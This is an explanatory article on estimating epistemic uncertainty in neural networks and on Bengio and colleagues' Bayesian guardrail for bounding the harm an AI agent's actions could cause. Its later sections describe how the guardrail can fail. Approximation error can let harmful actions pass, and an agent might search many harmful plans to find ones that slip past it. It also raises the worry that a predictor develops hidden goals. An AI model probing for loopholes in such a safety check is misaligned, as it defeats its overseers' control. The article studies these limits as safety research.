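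Sommer and Rügamer concede that the benefit of epistemic uncertainty for open-ended writing is still unclear. A text can have many good continuations, so a model's distribution over next words can be wide even when there is little uncertainty about the distribution itself. They see a stronger argument for using epistemic uncertainty when a language model works as a classifier, for example in sorting patients by urgency, because each input then has a right answer.

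### Choosing which data to collect

In active learning, people train a model on a small dataset, find the inputs about which it is most uncertain, obtain the correct answers for those, and train it again. Only the ranking of the inputs by uncertainty matters, so doubling every estimated standard deviation would change the calibration but not which inputs are chosen.

However, the ranking must reflect epistemic uncertainty, which a single classifier can't separate from label noise, even with temperature scaling. Mean-field Gaussians can also be too certain between clusters of data, where a new measurement would often be most informative.

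Farris and colleagues directly measured how well stated uncertainty ranks structures by error. They took the quarter of test structures with the highest stated uncertainty and calculated what share were also in the quarter with the largest errors. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Training data | Mean-field | Radial | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, 6,330 structures | 42% | 35% | 42% |
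| Titanium dioxide, 1,265 structures | 55% | 38% | 55% |
| Organic molecules | 35% | 33% | 53% |

On titanium dioxide, the mean-field fit was as useful as the ensemble by this measure, despite its larger errors and much worse log-likelihood. On the more varied molecules, it was only slightly better than guessing. Even with the best score, nearly half of the calculations would go to structures the model already predicted fairly well. Farris and colleagues didn't retrain the networks on the chosen structures, so the scores don't show how much faster the model would have improved. The most uncertain structures may also resemble one another, which would make calculating all of them wasteful.

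Gaussian processes are an older alternative to neural networks, and their posteriors can be computed exactly. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian processes remain the preferred choice for scientific discovery. With data from a few hundred expensive experiments, solving the linear system for the posterior takes a fraction of a second.

### Is a thousandfold prediction cost worth paying?

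Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as much computation per prediction as a single network, because each stored sample requires its own pass. Whether that matters depends on the size of the network and the value of each answer. A chemist who ranks 10,000 molecules with a network of a few thousand weights can run 1,000 passes for each molecule, but that would be impractical for a company that answers millions of questions an hour with a large language model.

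Papamarkou and colleagues argue that the computation for uncertainty should match that for an ordinary prediction, because the extra resources might otherwise be better used on a more accurate model. Even small ensembles fail this demanding standard, and the variational networks of Farris and colleagues fall further short. Their 20 weight samples took 0.64 to 0.71 seconds on the test set, compared with 0.03 seconds for the ensemble of five.

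Restricting the posterior to the last layer, as in the Llama 3 experiment, reduces computation because the frozen layers run only once per input. By our rough count of weights, ten versions of the last layer then take about twice the computation of a single model. Another option is to run one network on every input and the full set only when that network is uncertain. If 2% of inputs go on to 800 networks, the average is 17 passes per input instead of 800, but the full set doesn't check the first network's confident mistakes.

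Most of the samples are unnecessary for estimating an average prediction. If the probability the networks give to a class has a standard deviation of 0.2 across the posterior, 30 independent samples estimate the average to within about 0.04, and 800 samples to within about 0.007. Few decisions depend on the difference. Estimates of unlikely outcomes need many samples, as Sommer and Rügamer note. If networks with 0.1% of the posterior probability predict an accident and the rest don't, 800 independent samples will include none of those networks 45% of the time.

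### Bounding the chance of a rare harm

Conformal prediction is of little use for very rare events. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most one in a million takes at least 999,999 held-out examples, and with fewer, the prediction set contains every possible answer. Nobody can collect that many examples by repeating an action that might be disastrous.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a Bayesian alternative, a "Scientist AI" that would keep a posterior over theories of the world, favouring simple theories that fit the data, and answer questions by averaging over them. A system that commits to one theory when several fit equally well can be confident and wrong, which the paper describes as a source of harm.

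Averaging over the posterior is not cautious enough on its own. Suppose theories with 99% of the posterior probability give an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while one theory with the remaining 1% gives it a 90% chance. The average is about 1%, which may look acceptable, but if the unlikely theory is true, the real chance is 90%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that rejects an action if any plausible theory's estimate of the chance of harm exceeds a threshold.

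To decide which theories are plausible, rank them by posterior probability. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory $\tau^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau\ \text{plausible}} P(\text{harm}\mid x, \tau)$$

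for every action $x$ at every time. The reason is that the true theory generates the data, so the reciprocal of its posterior probability does not rise on average. The chance that the reciprocal ever grows 100-fold is then at most 1 in 100. In other words, there is a 99% chance that the posterior probability of the truth never falls below 1% of its prior. If the prior was one in a thousand, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.00001, and the guardrail must consider theories that look almost refuted.

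The proof allows the data to come from an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns, but it requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability. A neural network's weights are continuous, so each setting has probability zero and the condition on $\alpha$ can't hold. Applying the bound to a network would require grouping the weight settings into a list of distinct theories, at least one of which is correct.

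Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that repeatedly chooses among ten actions and "dies" if a reward is too high. There were only 1,024 theories, so they could calculate the posterior exactly. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of harm, and the agent often died. Intermediate values worked about as well as averaging over the posterior. The threshold applies to each action separately, so an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of death, has a 93% chance of dying.

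An approximate posterior makes matters worse, because the highest estimate depends on the least probable theories. If an approximation $q$ omits the theory with 1% of the posterior but matches the exact posterior on everything else, the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is only 0.01, so a variational fit of this kind would look almost perfect by its ELBO. The average estimate of harm falls only from 1% to 0.1%, but the highest estimate falls from 90% to 0.1%, so the guardrail allows the action.

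Sampling doesn't reliably solve this problem. Suppose each of eight chains starts in a region chosen according to the regions' posterior probabilities and never leaves it. There is a 92% chance that none of them visits a region with 1% of the posterior probability, however long they run.

The guarantee still holds if $q$ never understates the true theory's posterior probability by more than a known factor $c$, provided $\alpha$ is divided by $c$. But nobody knows which theory is true, so $c$ has to hold for all of them, and none of the usual measures of quality, such as calibration, log predictive density or the ELBO, gives a value for it. Mixing some of the prior into $q$ puts a bound on $c$, but the guardrail would then retain alarming theories that the data have already refuted, and it would reject many harmless actions.

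Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error among their open problems, along with estimating the posterior efficiently and avoiding excessive caution. They suggest training a network to produce posterior samples directly, as the encoder of a variational autoencoder does, but they consider the set of plausible theories much harder to approximate than the posterior. They also worry an agent might learn to find loopholes in the estimate. A guardrail that wrongly passes one harmful action in a thousand may be tolerable when actions are chosen at random, but an agent that searches through 10,000 harmful plans for ones that get past it would find about ten.

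In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio emphasises that the bound needs "only" unlimited computing, not unlimited data, so safety could improve as computers do. This is attractive because many other risks grow with computing power. But the bound is exact only in the limit, and no known method measures how far a finite computation is from that limit.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, addresses a different danger, that a predictor could develop hidden goals during training. LawZero, the nonprofit that released the work, explains in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that training would reward the predictor for how well its hypotheses explain the data, and never for the consequences of its answers. Serious harm would then require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers,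 which training gives the predictor no incentive to develop. The argument rests on stated assumptions, for which the team proposes experiments, and LawZero says it does not cover one-off honest mistakes. LawZero also plans to use the predictor as a guardrail for other AI systems. In that role, an approximation that misses the one theory predicting harm would be an honest mistake, and a single such mistake could allow the harm.
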